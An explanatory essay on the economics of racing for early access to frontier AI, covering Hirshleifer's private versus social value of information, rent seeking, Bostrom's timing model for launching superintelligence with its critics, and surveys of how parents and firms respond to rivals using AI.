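# Why states and firms might pay heavily for early access to frontier AI, and what this implies for slowing down

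## Why might early access to AI be worth more to its buyer than to the world?

Frontier AI is the most capable AI at a given time, released or not. Only a few companies build it, and governments and businesses compete to get it early. How hard they compete depends on their willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give up to get something. This can be far above the price. For example, a diabetic would give up nearly everything for insulin that costs a few dollars.

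Someone who pays for early AI gets the AI itself and may also get a lead, meaning the time by which one competitor has a given AI capability before another. Unlike the benefit of a better computer, a lead disappears when every firm buys it, because if they all get their AI a year sooner, none gains a year on the others. So the total that separate buyers would pay can be much larger than the social value of speed, which is what everyone together gains if everyone gets the same AI sooner.

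### Buying access, building, and everyone having it sooner

The simplest way to get a lead is to buy access to a model that others cannot yet use. Leicht's *Cut Off* recounts that in early April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it only to a few selected companies. In late June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organizations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). These organizations gained a lead over competitors without access, without having to build anything themselves.

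A competitor can also fund its own development, which means paying for chips, power, buildings and researchers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay in starting up an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center would cost more than $500 million over the center's life, or over 5 percent of its total value. On that estimate, a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual US power price to start a year sooner. But the $500 million is the value to one owner. Some of it may be new output, and some may be business taken from other data centers.

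If the whole world gets AI a year sooner, people get whatever benefits it offers, such as better medicines or cheaper software, a year earlier, but nobody gains an advantage over anybody else. A buyer who pays for a lead is paying for some of those benefits and also for an advantage over rivals, which the world as a whole cannot have.

### Hirshleifer's argument

The economist Paul Samuelson imagined a person who always receives crucial news one second before everyone else. As Paul Krugman recalled in a post reproduced by Econlib (2013), the extra second has minimal social value, yet the private rewards could be huge. Hirshleifer (1971) made the full argument in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Most economists at the time thought that private firms did too little research, because an inventor captures only part of what an invention is worth to others. Hirshleifer pointed to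 an incentive that pushes the other way, which is that whoever knows something first can profit by trading with people who do not know it yet.

The people in his main example are all alike. Each has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year under one condition (call it good weather) or 80 under the other (bad weather). Everyone puts the chance of good weather at 60 percent. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and one that pays one unit in a bad year costs 0.5. At these prices nobody wants to trade.

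Now one person secretly learns for certain that next year will be good. Claims on bad-year corn are therefore worthless, but nobody else knows that. This person sells 80 such claims for 40 units of today's corn, then uses the 40 units to buy 133 good-year claims. Next year this person has 333 units instead of 200. Secret news of a bad year works the same way and yields 200 units instead of 80. No extra corn has grown in either case, so the whole gain comes from the neighbors' corn.

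Hirshleifer then asked how much the community should pay an outsider to tell everyone the news at once, and answered "None at all!" Prices would jump immediately, so nobody could trade at the old ones, and everyone would eat what they would have eaten anyway.

Hirshleifer measured the private gain in expected utility, a score for how well off a person expects to be. Secret knowledge raises it from 9.537 to 10.210, or to 10.883 if the person stakes everything on the news and trades again once it is public. Because he assumed that utility grows with the logarithm of corn, these scores can be converted into willingness to pay. A person would give up about 29 percent of everything they own for the secret, or about 49 percent with the chance to speculate, while the same news given to everyone is worth zero.

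Hirshleifer also considered a less extreme case, in which corn can be grown as well as traded. Each person can give up one unit today to grow 2.5 extra units next year, but has to choose in advance whether the extra crop will come up in a good year or a bad one. Public news is now useful because everyone plants the right crop, but the same conversion puts its value at only about 0.4 percent of each person's wealth, while secret news is still worth about 29 percent. Someone with secret news of a good year would even plant the wrong crop, because claims to bad-year corn still fetch the higher price and can be sold before the neighbors find out.

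Unlike the weather, which everyone learns in time, AI is an invention that does things nobody could do before. Hirshleifer dealt with inventions too, and separated their "technological" effects, which are real improvements in what people can produce, from their "pecuniary" effects, which are shifts of wealth as prices change. His example was Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to enforce the patent. Whitney could instead have bet on the price of cotton or cotton-growing land, since he knew before anyone else what was coming. But Hirshleifer found that the sizes of the two effects need not be related. For some inventions the shifts of wealth will draw in too much effort, and for others the inventor will still earn too little. His paper is good evidence that the gap between private and social value can be enormous, but it gives no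 reason to assume so for any particular technology.

Uneasy Money's *Hirshleifer on the Private and Social Value of Information*, a commentary on the paper, points out that if somebody else would have made a discovery later anyway, society owes the first inventor only the benefits gained in the interval, not all the benefits that follow. The social value of getting AI sooner is limited in the same way. Even if AI transforms the world, having it a year earlier could be worth only a modest amount.

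### Two countries

A toy example puts the pieces together. Its numbers are invented and estimate nothing.

In a simple example, two countries each have wealth of 100. A seller offers both an advanced AI one year sooner than they would otherwise get it. A country that buys gains 3 from using the AI, whether or not its rival also has it. This is its own gain, *g*. If only one country has the AI, it also takes 60 from the other, perhaps by winning its customers and investors, or perhaps by force. This is shifted wealth, *t*, which adds nothing to the two countries' combined wealth. If both have the AI, neither can take anything from the other.

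| | Wealth before paying | Wealth at a price of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country buys | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Only one country buys | 163 and 40 | 113 and 40 |
| Both countries buy | 103 and 103 | 53 and 53 |

If the rival stays out, a country has 163 with the AI and 100 without it, so the AI is worth 63. If the rival buys, the country has 103 with the AI and 40 without it, again a difference of 63. Willingness to pay is *g* + *t* in both cases, although the 60 is a gain in the first and an avoided loss in the second. Each country would therefore pay up to 63 percent of its wealth, whatever it expects the other to do. At a price of 50, both buy and both end with 53. Together they have paid 100 for speed with a social value of 6, or 3 for each country.

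This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by making a certain choice whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither had made it. The example has this form only at prices between 3 and 63. Below 3, both countries are glad they bought, and above 63, neither buys. Whether the real competition has the same form is disputed. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it does not.

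*Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) showed that buyers who want to keep a good from a rival will pay a preemptive amount on top of what the good is worth to its owner. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) proved that when the harm to those who miss out is much larger than the value to the owner, a seller earns most by collecting payments and selling to nobody. Its motivating case was Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but worried about who else might get them, and both made large payments as Ukraine gave them up. In 1994 American support included $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling.

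Their seller has a single object, whereas a developer can sell the same model to any number of customers. *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities* (2020) studies goods that can be sold this way, using data as its example. Even when copies cost nothing, the seller has to consider how buyers compete with each other before deciding whom to supply and at what price. In the two-country example, a seller who could credibly threaten to supply the rival of any country that refused could charge each country 63 and sell to both, for 126 in total. The seller could instead charge each country 60 for a promise to sell to neither, for 120 in total, so only 6 of the 126 is payment for what the AI does.

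### Transfers and waste

The countries end with 53 each, but the effect on the world depends on where their money went. If they paid a seller, and supplying the AI cost the seller nothing, then the seller has 100 and the three together have 206, which is 6 more than before. The payment was a transfer that made the countries poorer and the seller richer.

Suppose instead that there is no seller, and each country spends 50 on its own development, using chips and engineers that would otherwise have produced something else. The countries again have 53 each, but now nobody has the other 100. The total is 106, so the world has wasted 94. Each country's outcome is the same in both cases, so we can't infer the loss to the world from how much the competitors are willing to pay.

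Transfers also tend to create waste. A transfer does not itself make society poorer, but the real resources people spend competing for it are lost. Economists call this rent seeking, a concept that *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) traces to Gordon Tullock's work of 1967. The seller in the example collects 100, and a prize of that size would attract others who want to be the seller.

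Financial trading provides an unusually clear real example of speed being worth more to its buyers than to the world. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fiber-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) reports that the cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Trading firms reportedly paid as much as $300,000 a month for access, the Richmond Fed noted. Those fees only moved money from the firms to the cable's owner, but the digging used up labor and materials, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete.

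The Big Questions' *High Frequency Rentseeking* (2014) compares the expensive cable, which saves three thousandths of a second, with a new orange grove. A new grove slightly lowers the value of existing groves, but customers gain whatever the other growers lose. A slightly faster cable can destroy most of the value of the slower one without a comparable gain to customers.

The race for speed did not eliminate the profit, either. Budish and colleagues studied one recurring opportunity, in which the prices of two securities that track the same index briefly drift apart. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 but only 7 by 2011, because firms kept getting faster. The profit per unit traded hardly changed, so firms had to spend more and more to win the same money. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) examined nine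 weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed orders that show who lost each race. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and an average race was worth about £2. Extrapolated to stock markets worldwide, such races were worth roughly $5 billion a year.

AI is a less clear case, because a year of better AI can't be dismissed as nearly worthless to society the way a few millionths of a second can. Spending on development is also rarely pure waste. Part of the price of a chip is the chipmaker's profit, which is a transfer rather than a loss to society, and a data center built in a hurry can still be used after the race.

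### What the example takes for granted

Both countries end up worse off in the example because *g* is small and *t* is large. Suppose instead that a country gains 60 from using the AI and a lone holder takes only 3 from its rival. Each country would still pay up to 63, and both would still buy at a price of 50, but both would now end up better off, with 110. A huge bid for early AI is therefore consistent with either a ruinous race or a sensible investment. To tell which it is, we need evidence on what people gain when everyone has the AI sooner.

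It also takes evidence on how much a lead shifts, and experts disagree about that. A RAND report on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until early advantages erode. A Lawfare article argues that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If a year's lead shifted 5 instead of 60, each country would pay at most 8. The size of the shift depends on law and politics as well as technology, since a country that falls behind loses less if it keeps what it owns and can still trade with the leader and invest there.

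The example also leaves out danger. Stafford and Trager (2022) observe in *IAEA Solution* that new technologies often bring private benefits and widely shared risks. If rushing makes a catastrophe more likely and the catastrophe would strike both countries, each will count only its own share of the harm when deciding how much to pay for speed. If all the harm fell on the country that rushed, that country would already have subtracted it from its bid.

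## How much does the world gain if everyone gets advanced AI sooner?

In the two-country example, having the AI a year sooner was worth only 3 to each country once both had it. To replace that invented number, we need to estimate how much the world would gain if everyone got the same AI a year sooner.

### One extra year

Suppose AI will multiply everyone's income by *k*, and the world can have it either today or a year from today. After the first year, the two futures are identical. By getting AI sooner, the world therefore gains one extra year at the higher income, no matter how long the benefits last.

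We need two assumptions to compare that year with the rest of the future. The first is logarithmic utility, which Hirshleifer also used. It means that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, whether from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000. The second is a discount rate, *d*, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year of waiting. At a rate of 4 percent, an endless series of equal yearly benefits is worth 25 times a single year's benefit, because 1 divided by 0.04 is 25.

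The extra year adds ln *k* to well-being, where ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose that people pay for it by giving up a share *x* of their consumption this year and in every later year. That costs them −ln(1 − *x*) each year, and −ln(1 − *x*)/*d* over the whole future. The most they would pay is the share that makes the cost equal to the gain:

x = 1 − k^(−d)

If AI doubles incomes and the discount rate is 4 percent, this comes to 1 − 2^(−0.04), or about 2.7 percent. People would give up that share of all their future consumption to have the doubling a year sooner. The table gives results for other cases.

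| Discount rate | Incomes 1.5 times as high | Incomes 2 times as high | Incomes 10 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| 8% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 16.8% |

Speed is worth more at a higher discount rate, even though a higher rate makes future benefits count for less. This is because the extra year comes first, while the payments stretch over all the years after it. At 8 percent, the whole future counts for as much as 12.5 years, so one better year is a large part of it, compared with 100 years at 1 percent. If the AI is still ten years away, the extra year also comes later, and at 4 percent the value of bringing the doubling forward falls from 2.7 percent to 1.8 percent.

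Nobody knows what *k* will be. Wachter infers future growth from the amount of money going into AI, and estimates that productivity will rise roughly 2.7-fold in the near term. The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is much lower, at about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If incomes rise as much as productivity, getting advanced AI a year sooner is worth 3.9 percent of future consumption on Wachter's estimate and 0.03 percent on Acemoglu's.

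The formula also treats AI as a single jump in income. If AI instead makes incomes grow faster permanently, getting everything a year sooner leaves people richer at every later date by one year's growth. That gain is worth about 2 percent of future consumption at the usual 2 percent growth, 9 percent at 10 percent growth, and 23 percent at 30 percent growth.

The assumption of logarithmic utility matters most when the jump in income is large. Another common assumption is that well-being depends on −1/income, which means extra money loses its value faster. A year at today's income then looks like hardship compared with the wealth that follows, and people hardly miss what they give up from that wealth. At a 4 percent discount rate, they would give up about 4 percent of future consumption to have their income double a year sooner, but 26 percent to have it rise tenfold a year sooner.

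### A trillion dollars for 18 days

These shares amount to a great deal of money, even if they sound small. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) imagined that US income per person grows by 2.1 percent in one year and by the usual 2 percent in every later year. GDP per person is around $90,000, so the average American would be about $90 a year richer from then on. Over 25 working years and 340 million people, that adds up to $765 billion.

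Clancy also assumed that medicine would advance 5 percent faster during that year, which would add 1.8 days to the average life. The US health department values an extra year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. At the lowest figure, the extra days are worth $479 billion across the population, which brings the total to about $1.2 trillion. A more detailed model, which discounts future benefits and includes people not yet born, gives the same total under its default settings.

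The $1.2 trillion estimate is the value of a 5 percent boost to one year's progress, which puts the United States about 18 days ahead. It covers only that country and isn't specific to AI. A full year ahead would be worth about 20 times as much, or $25 trillion, roughly four-fifths of a year's US output. Krier (2026) used the $1.2 trillion estimate to argue against pausing AI, pointing to the lost value, the poverty that would persist and the deaths from delayed medicine, but it isn't an estimate of what a pause would cost.

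The $25 trillion is consistent with the percentages above. The income part of it comes from Americans being 2 percent richer than they otherwise would have been. That is a modest gain for one person, but Clancy gets to trillions because so many people share it for so long. Whether the world should care about the percentage or the dollars depends on what it would have to give up in exchange, and it would lose far more than a few percent in a catastrophe.

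### The people who die waiting

If higher incomes arrive a year late, people lose one year of the extra income, but those who die waiting for a cure lose everything it would have given them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population.

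Suppose superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could cure aging as well as disease. Bostrom calculates that if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about another 1,400 years on average. A year's delay would then lower the average person's chance of living that long by about 0.7 percentage points, a loss of between nine and ten years of expected life.

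Most of those years are far in the future, so discounting at 4 percent reduces the loss to about 0.17 of a year. Even so, at the health department's values, avoiding that loss is worth between $50,000 and $250,000 to each American. A year of doubled income would bring the average American an extra $90,000, so the lives saved could be worth more than the extra income.

All this assumes that cures arrive a year sooner if AI does. Clinical trials take years, but if they take the same time whenever they start, starting a year earlier still saves a year. If the limit is instead the number of trials hospitals can run, or the money to treat people in poor countries, getting AI a year sooner will bring cures forward by less than a year.

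### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, given that the launch might kill everyone. He takes a person-affecting stance, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks launching is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die without superintelligence.

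In his simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. People have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97 percent is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

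A risky launch can be better than never launching but much worse than waiting, so the later models let the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today. In the model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without a launch, which implies a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. Someone who dies during a year's wait misses a launch that had an 80 percent chance of success, so waiting lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by about 2 percentage points. Allowing for the few who would have died anyway, waiting is worthwhile if the year cuts the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points.

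The model's constant death rate makes the number of deaths during a short wait too high. About 0.75 percent of the population actually dies each year, less than a third of the rate in the model, because most people alive today are not close to death. At the actual rate, a year's wait would need to cut a 20 percent risk by only about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. The model is more accurate over several decades, since people now in their thirties and forties will grow old.

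*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many combinations of risk and safety progress. The table below comes from a version that discounts the future at 3 percent, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good, and values each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before. The number in brackets is the risk remaining at launch.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
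|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait (5%) | No wait (5%) | 4 months (4%) |
| 20% | 4 days (20%) | 1.1 years (18%) | 2.3 years (4%) |
| 50% | 4.4 years (48%) | 8.4 years (21%) | 3.6 years (4%) |
| 80% | 32 years (58%) | 12.5 years (21%) | 4.2 years (4%) |

These declines are proportional, so a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is 18 percent after one year. Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Most of the waits are under ten years, but in the model, launch often comes while the risk is still around 20 percent, and sometimes while it is close to 50 percent.

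The most detailed models divide the wait into the time before AGI is built and a deliberate pause before it is widely deployed. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent. The risk falls by 10 percent a year until AGI is built, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about four months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best choice would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

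His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it. The easiest way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its own lead, since this takes no new law or treaty. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months, so a leader that paused for longer would be overtaken. He also warns that a badly run pause could backfire by pushing development into less careful countries or secret military programs, or by letting cheaper chips pile up and make progress more sudden when the pause ended.

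### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom first objects that the model leaves out future generations. Many people want humanity to continue, but the model counts only their own years of life. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk in the model can also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent in the model to the certain death of 20 percent of people, although humanity is sure to survive only in the second case.

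Even a little concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. In the paper's simplest timing model, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. People who cared only about their own lifespan would launch in about 9 years, at a risk of 32 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 percent.

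Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He guesses, without survey data, that most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. People do accept risky surgery, but they choose that risk for themselves, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who would have refused. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree first, and he criticizes the paper for never mentioning consent.

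His last complaint is about how people will use the paper, because it recommends speed in memorable phrases while Bostrom can always say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and that he left the interests of future generations for later work. He has told critics that he doesn't think the person-affecting stance is right all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments care far more about their current citizens than about people who might exist thousands of years from now.

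That is a fair description of most governments, but it doesn't justify the model. Governments spend money on storing nuclear waste and limiting climate change, so they give future people at least some weight, which is enough to double the wait in the calculation above. The objection about consent remains unanswered.

Bostrom accepts that AI might not be the only way to live much longer. He writes that if people became confident that medicine would soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent without advanced AI, waiting 50 years for safer AI would be no worse for them than waiting less than 10 years is now. But he treats this as a variation on his main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

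### Delay and permanent loss

Longtermists, who believe that the interests of people in the far future matter a great deal, argue that the timing of AI mostly affects when good things happen, while a catastrophe could prevent them from ever happening. EA Forum's *Speeding up development* traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who in 2013 separated speeding up progress from changing its direction.

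In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord represents how well humanity is doing at each moment as a curve, and the value of the future as the area under it. Speeding up all progress by a year moves the whole curve one year to the left. The world's gain depends on what happens at the other end of the curve, as he explains in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024).

If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, then advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with a year at the final quality, which could be much better. But if humanity will end because of something it invents, that invention also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year at today's quality of life and get nothing in return. Speeding up is then bad overall. Ord does not claim to know which ending is more likely.

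Suppose humanity could last another million years at a steady quality of life. Even with a fixed end date, a year's delay would lose only about a millionth of the total value, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. When only people alive today counted, a year's delay had to cut a 20 percent risk by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, which is thousands of times as much. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on the longtermist view if they make extinction less likely.

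Discounting would remove most of this difference. At a 4 percent discount rate, one year is worth 4 percent of the future's total value however long humanity lasts, and people living a thousand years from now count for almost nothing. Forethought's essay argues that a case for progress that depends on ignoring future people is only a case for impatience. Many economists would answer that people are impatient and that public decisions should respect this. Readers who favor different discount rates will disagree about delay even if they accept all the same facts about AI.

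Getting AI a year sooner also wouldn't bring everything else forward. If laws and safety research stay on their old schedule, the world has a year less to prepare. The curve then changes shape as well as moving earlier, and its value could rise or fall by much more than a year's worth.

### Does growth make the world safer?

People who think extinction matters most can also argue for speed, on the grounds that faster growth makes extinction less likely. *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell described in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, gives two reasons. The first is that if a technology is dangerous until people have learned to control it, learning faster shortens the dangerous period. A society that gets through the dangerous stages in five years has less time for an accident than one that takes twenty.

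The other reason is that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. As people get richer, another dollar of spending adds less to their lives, and staying alive becomes more valuable because life is better, so they give up a larger share of their income to avoid disaster. Aschenbrenner and Trammell expect the risk of extinction to rise at first as dangerous technologies spread, and then to fall as societies become rich enough to put safety first. Pollution similarly rose and then fell in many countries as they industrialized.

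The first reason applies only to dangers that build up over time. A world with poorly guarded nuclear weapons runs some risk every year, so it is safer to spend fewer years that way. But the main danger of superintelligence may come from the launch itself, and launching sooner doesn't reduce that danger. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes, the best time to launch is when the rate at which safety is improving equals the rate of risk from other dangers. If research is making AI safer by 10 percent a year and other dangers pose a total risk of 1 percent a year, it is better to keep waiting.

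The second reason depends on who makes the decisions. The paper models a single planner who chooses to buy more safety as they become richer. Rival companies and governments may not, even if they are rich, because each fears that the others will overtake it while it is being careful. Wealth also takes time to turn into safety, so if AI makes the world rich and dangerous in the same few years, the extra money may come too late for the researchers and institutions that need it. The economist Chad Jones, who also models growth and extinction risk, is more cautious about using AI for economic gain alone, although he would accept more risk if AI could lengthen lives.

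### When is the gain modest?

If AI doubles incomes once and barely changes lifespans, getting it a year sooner is worth about 2.7 percent of future consumption at a 4 percent discount rate. That is close to the 3 in the two-country example. A tenfold rise in incomes would make it 8.8 percent, still far below the 60 that a lone holder could take from its rival.

The gain is more than modest if AI permanently raises growth to 10 percent a year or more, or if incomes rise tenfold and extra money quickly loses its value. It is also more than modest for people alive today if AI would end most deaths and nothing else could do so soon. In that case, the world has a strong reason to want AI quickly even without any rivalry. These estimates assume that the extra speed adds no danger. If getting AI a year sooner makes a catastrophe even one percentage point more likely, the loss could cancel the gain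 for people alive today, and would be thousands of times larger than the gain if future generations count equally.

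## Why do firms and people pay more for AI when their rivals have it?

A user would pay at most the difference between how well they would do with AI and how well they would do without it. Rivals' use of AI can change both. When a competitor gets AI, a firm may lose customers or have to cut its prices, and a student may slip down the class ranking. Such harm makes them willing to pay more for AI only if having it would undo some of the damage.

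An invented example shows why. A firm has 1,000 customers and makes $5 on each. AI would cut its costs by $2 per customer.

| What the rival does | Firm's profit without AI | Firm's profit with AI | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no AI | $5,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| Uses AI to cut its price by $2, which the firm has to match | $3,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Uses AI to attract 400 of the firm's customers, who stay if the firm has AI too | $3,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 |
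| Uses AI to attract 400 of the firm's customers, who leave in any case | $3,000 | $4,200 | $1,200 |

A firm without AI loses $2,000 however its rival uses AI, but the amount it would pay for AI can stay the same, double or fall by 40 percent. It doubles when having AI would stop customers from leaving. It falls when they would leave anyway, because the firm then has fewer customers to save money on.

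If both firms buy AI and cut their prices, each makes $5,000, the same as before either had it, minus whatever it paid for the AI. The other $2,000 at each firm goes to its customers through lower prices. Adopting AI can therefore leave every firm worse off even when the world as a whole benefits.

In the two-country example, rivalry accounted for most of each country's bid, even though each would have bid the same whatever its rival chose. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model of firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm that sells to them. A firm keeps all the wages it saves but bears only its own share of the lost sales, so with ten equal firms, each ignores nine-tenths of the damage it causes. Its rivals' layoffs lower its profit but don't change how many of its own workers it is most profitable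 to replace. With the paper's illustrative numbers, firms in a very crowded market automate twice as many jobs as would be best for them as a group. The excess disappears if laid-off workers quickly find equally well-paid work.

### What parents would pay

The clearest evidence that people can be willing to pay more for AI when others use it comes from parents. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, surveyed 993 American parents of teenagers about a three-month premium chatbot subscription worth $60. Each parent stated the most they would pay for their child to have it if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI.

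To give parents a reason to answer honestly, the researchers picked one parent in every 100 and drew a random sum of money. If the parent valued the subscription at more than that sum, they got the subscription. Otherwise they got the money. A parent who exaggerated risked getting the subscription when they would have preferred the money.

Parents would pay $1.83 more for every extra 10 percentage points of teenagers using AI. Their average offer was about $23, so this trend implies they would offer roughly $17 when 20 percent of teenagers use AI and $28 when 80 percent do, an increase of more than 60 percent.

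About half of the parents also read about an experiment in which high-school students who had used AI scored nearly 20 percent lower on a later test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's quantitative skills, but they offered only 36 cents less than the other parents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading about the experiment did make parents more likely to prefer that no student could use AI (57 percent, compared with 44 percent of the others).

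Bursztyn and colleagues call this a rat race, in which parents pay for something they wish nobody had. They asked 458 parents who wanted no student to use AI why they let their own child use it. The most common answer, from 20 percent, was pressure to keep up. Others said their child used it only outside schoolwork, or that they couldn't control their child's use. The researchers consider the 20 percent a lower bound, since many parents' answers didn't explain their choice.

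The researchers also tested whether parents might instead have taken AI's popularity as a sign of its quality. They split another 674 parents into two groups, telling one that about 40 percent of teenagers in their state used AI and the other that about 80 percent did. The two groups rated the chatbot's quality almost equally.

One weakness of the experiment is that every parent answered for all four levels of use, so some may have raised their offers because the percentages went up. Another is that the researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, for failing a question on how the payment worked. The finding that parents ignore the risk is less secure than the effect of other teenagers' use. In a second experiment with 999 parents, which left out a reminder of AI's short-term benefits, reading about the risk lowered offers by about $4.

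If the trend is right, about $11 of the $28 depends on how many other teenagers use AI. Some of the remaining $17 may also come from rivalry, since parents may want their child to get ahead when few others have AI. The experiment can't separate this motive from the value of learning more.

### Do firms follow their competitors?

Two field experiments tested whether firms plan to use more AI when they learn that competitors use it. In late 2025, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, asked 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI. On average, they guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms the true figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy.

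The firms that saw the figures planned to spend 10.1 percent of their investment budget on AI over the next year, compared with 8.3 percent for the others. Baumann and colleagues estimate from such differences that a firm plans to put another 0.57 percent of its budget into AI for each additional 1 percent of domestic competitors that it expects to invest in AI. Expecting more foreign competitors to invest had no significant effect.

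A firm might follow its competitors because it fears losing to them, or because their investment suggests that AI is useful. Only the first reason involves rivalry. The response was about twice as strong in markets with many competitors as in concentrated ones, which we would expect if firms were afraid. But this comparison is statistically weak, and firms may learn more from domestic competitors because they work under similar conditions.

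The other experiment, reported in *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025), gave similar information to half of about 3,000 Italian firms. The information raised firms' plans to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on their plans to adopt AI, although the researchers couldn't rule out a modest one. The two experiments' results may be compatible, because the Italian survey asked whether firms would adopt AI, not how much they would invest. The EU survey found a clear effect on how much firms would invest, but its estimate for whether they would invest at all was too imprecise to show one.

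Both experiments measured plans, and neither measured what a firm would pay to be ahead. Executives do mention rivalry themselves. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), Western chief executives were more likely than those in India and Greater China to say they were investing in AI to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure. Across all regions, 94 percent of chief executives said they would maintain or increase their investment even if it didn't pay off within a year. Fear of rivals could explain this, but so could patience with a new technology.

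### What is access worth?

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much Americans value having AI at all. The researchers asked 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026 whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount showed how many users valued a month of AI at more than that amount.

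| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean compensation for one month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI far more than the rest. Half would give it up for a month for $11.40 or less, but 12 percent refused even $500. If we count those 12 percent at $500 each, they account for $60 of the mean, almost half of it. The median was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent users.

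These figures measure the value of having access to AI compared with having none. The value of a lead depends on the difference between the newest model and the one rivals have, which may be tiny even for someone who couldn't work without AI. In the survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several. This suggests that most users could replace one tool with another, so a lead may be worth little to them.

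The $172 billion may also differ from what the whole country would lose without AI. Each person imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it, so their answer includes any fear of falling behind colleagues or classmates, which wouldn't apply if everyone gave it up together. People also tend to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. But the $500 limit leaves out some of the value to the heaviest users.

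The mean is about $1,500 a year, less than 2 percent of US output per person. Most individual users would not give up a large share of their wealth for today's AI. They also don't have to pay the full $1,500. Consumers worldwide paid the main AI companies an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of the value the survey found in the United States alone.

### A small lead can win customers without raising prices much

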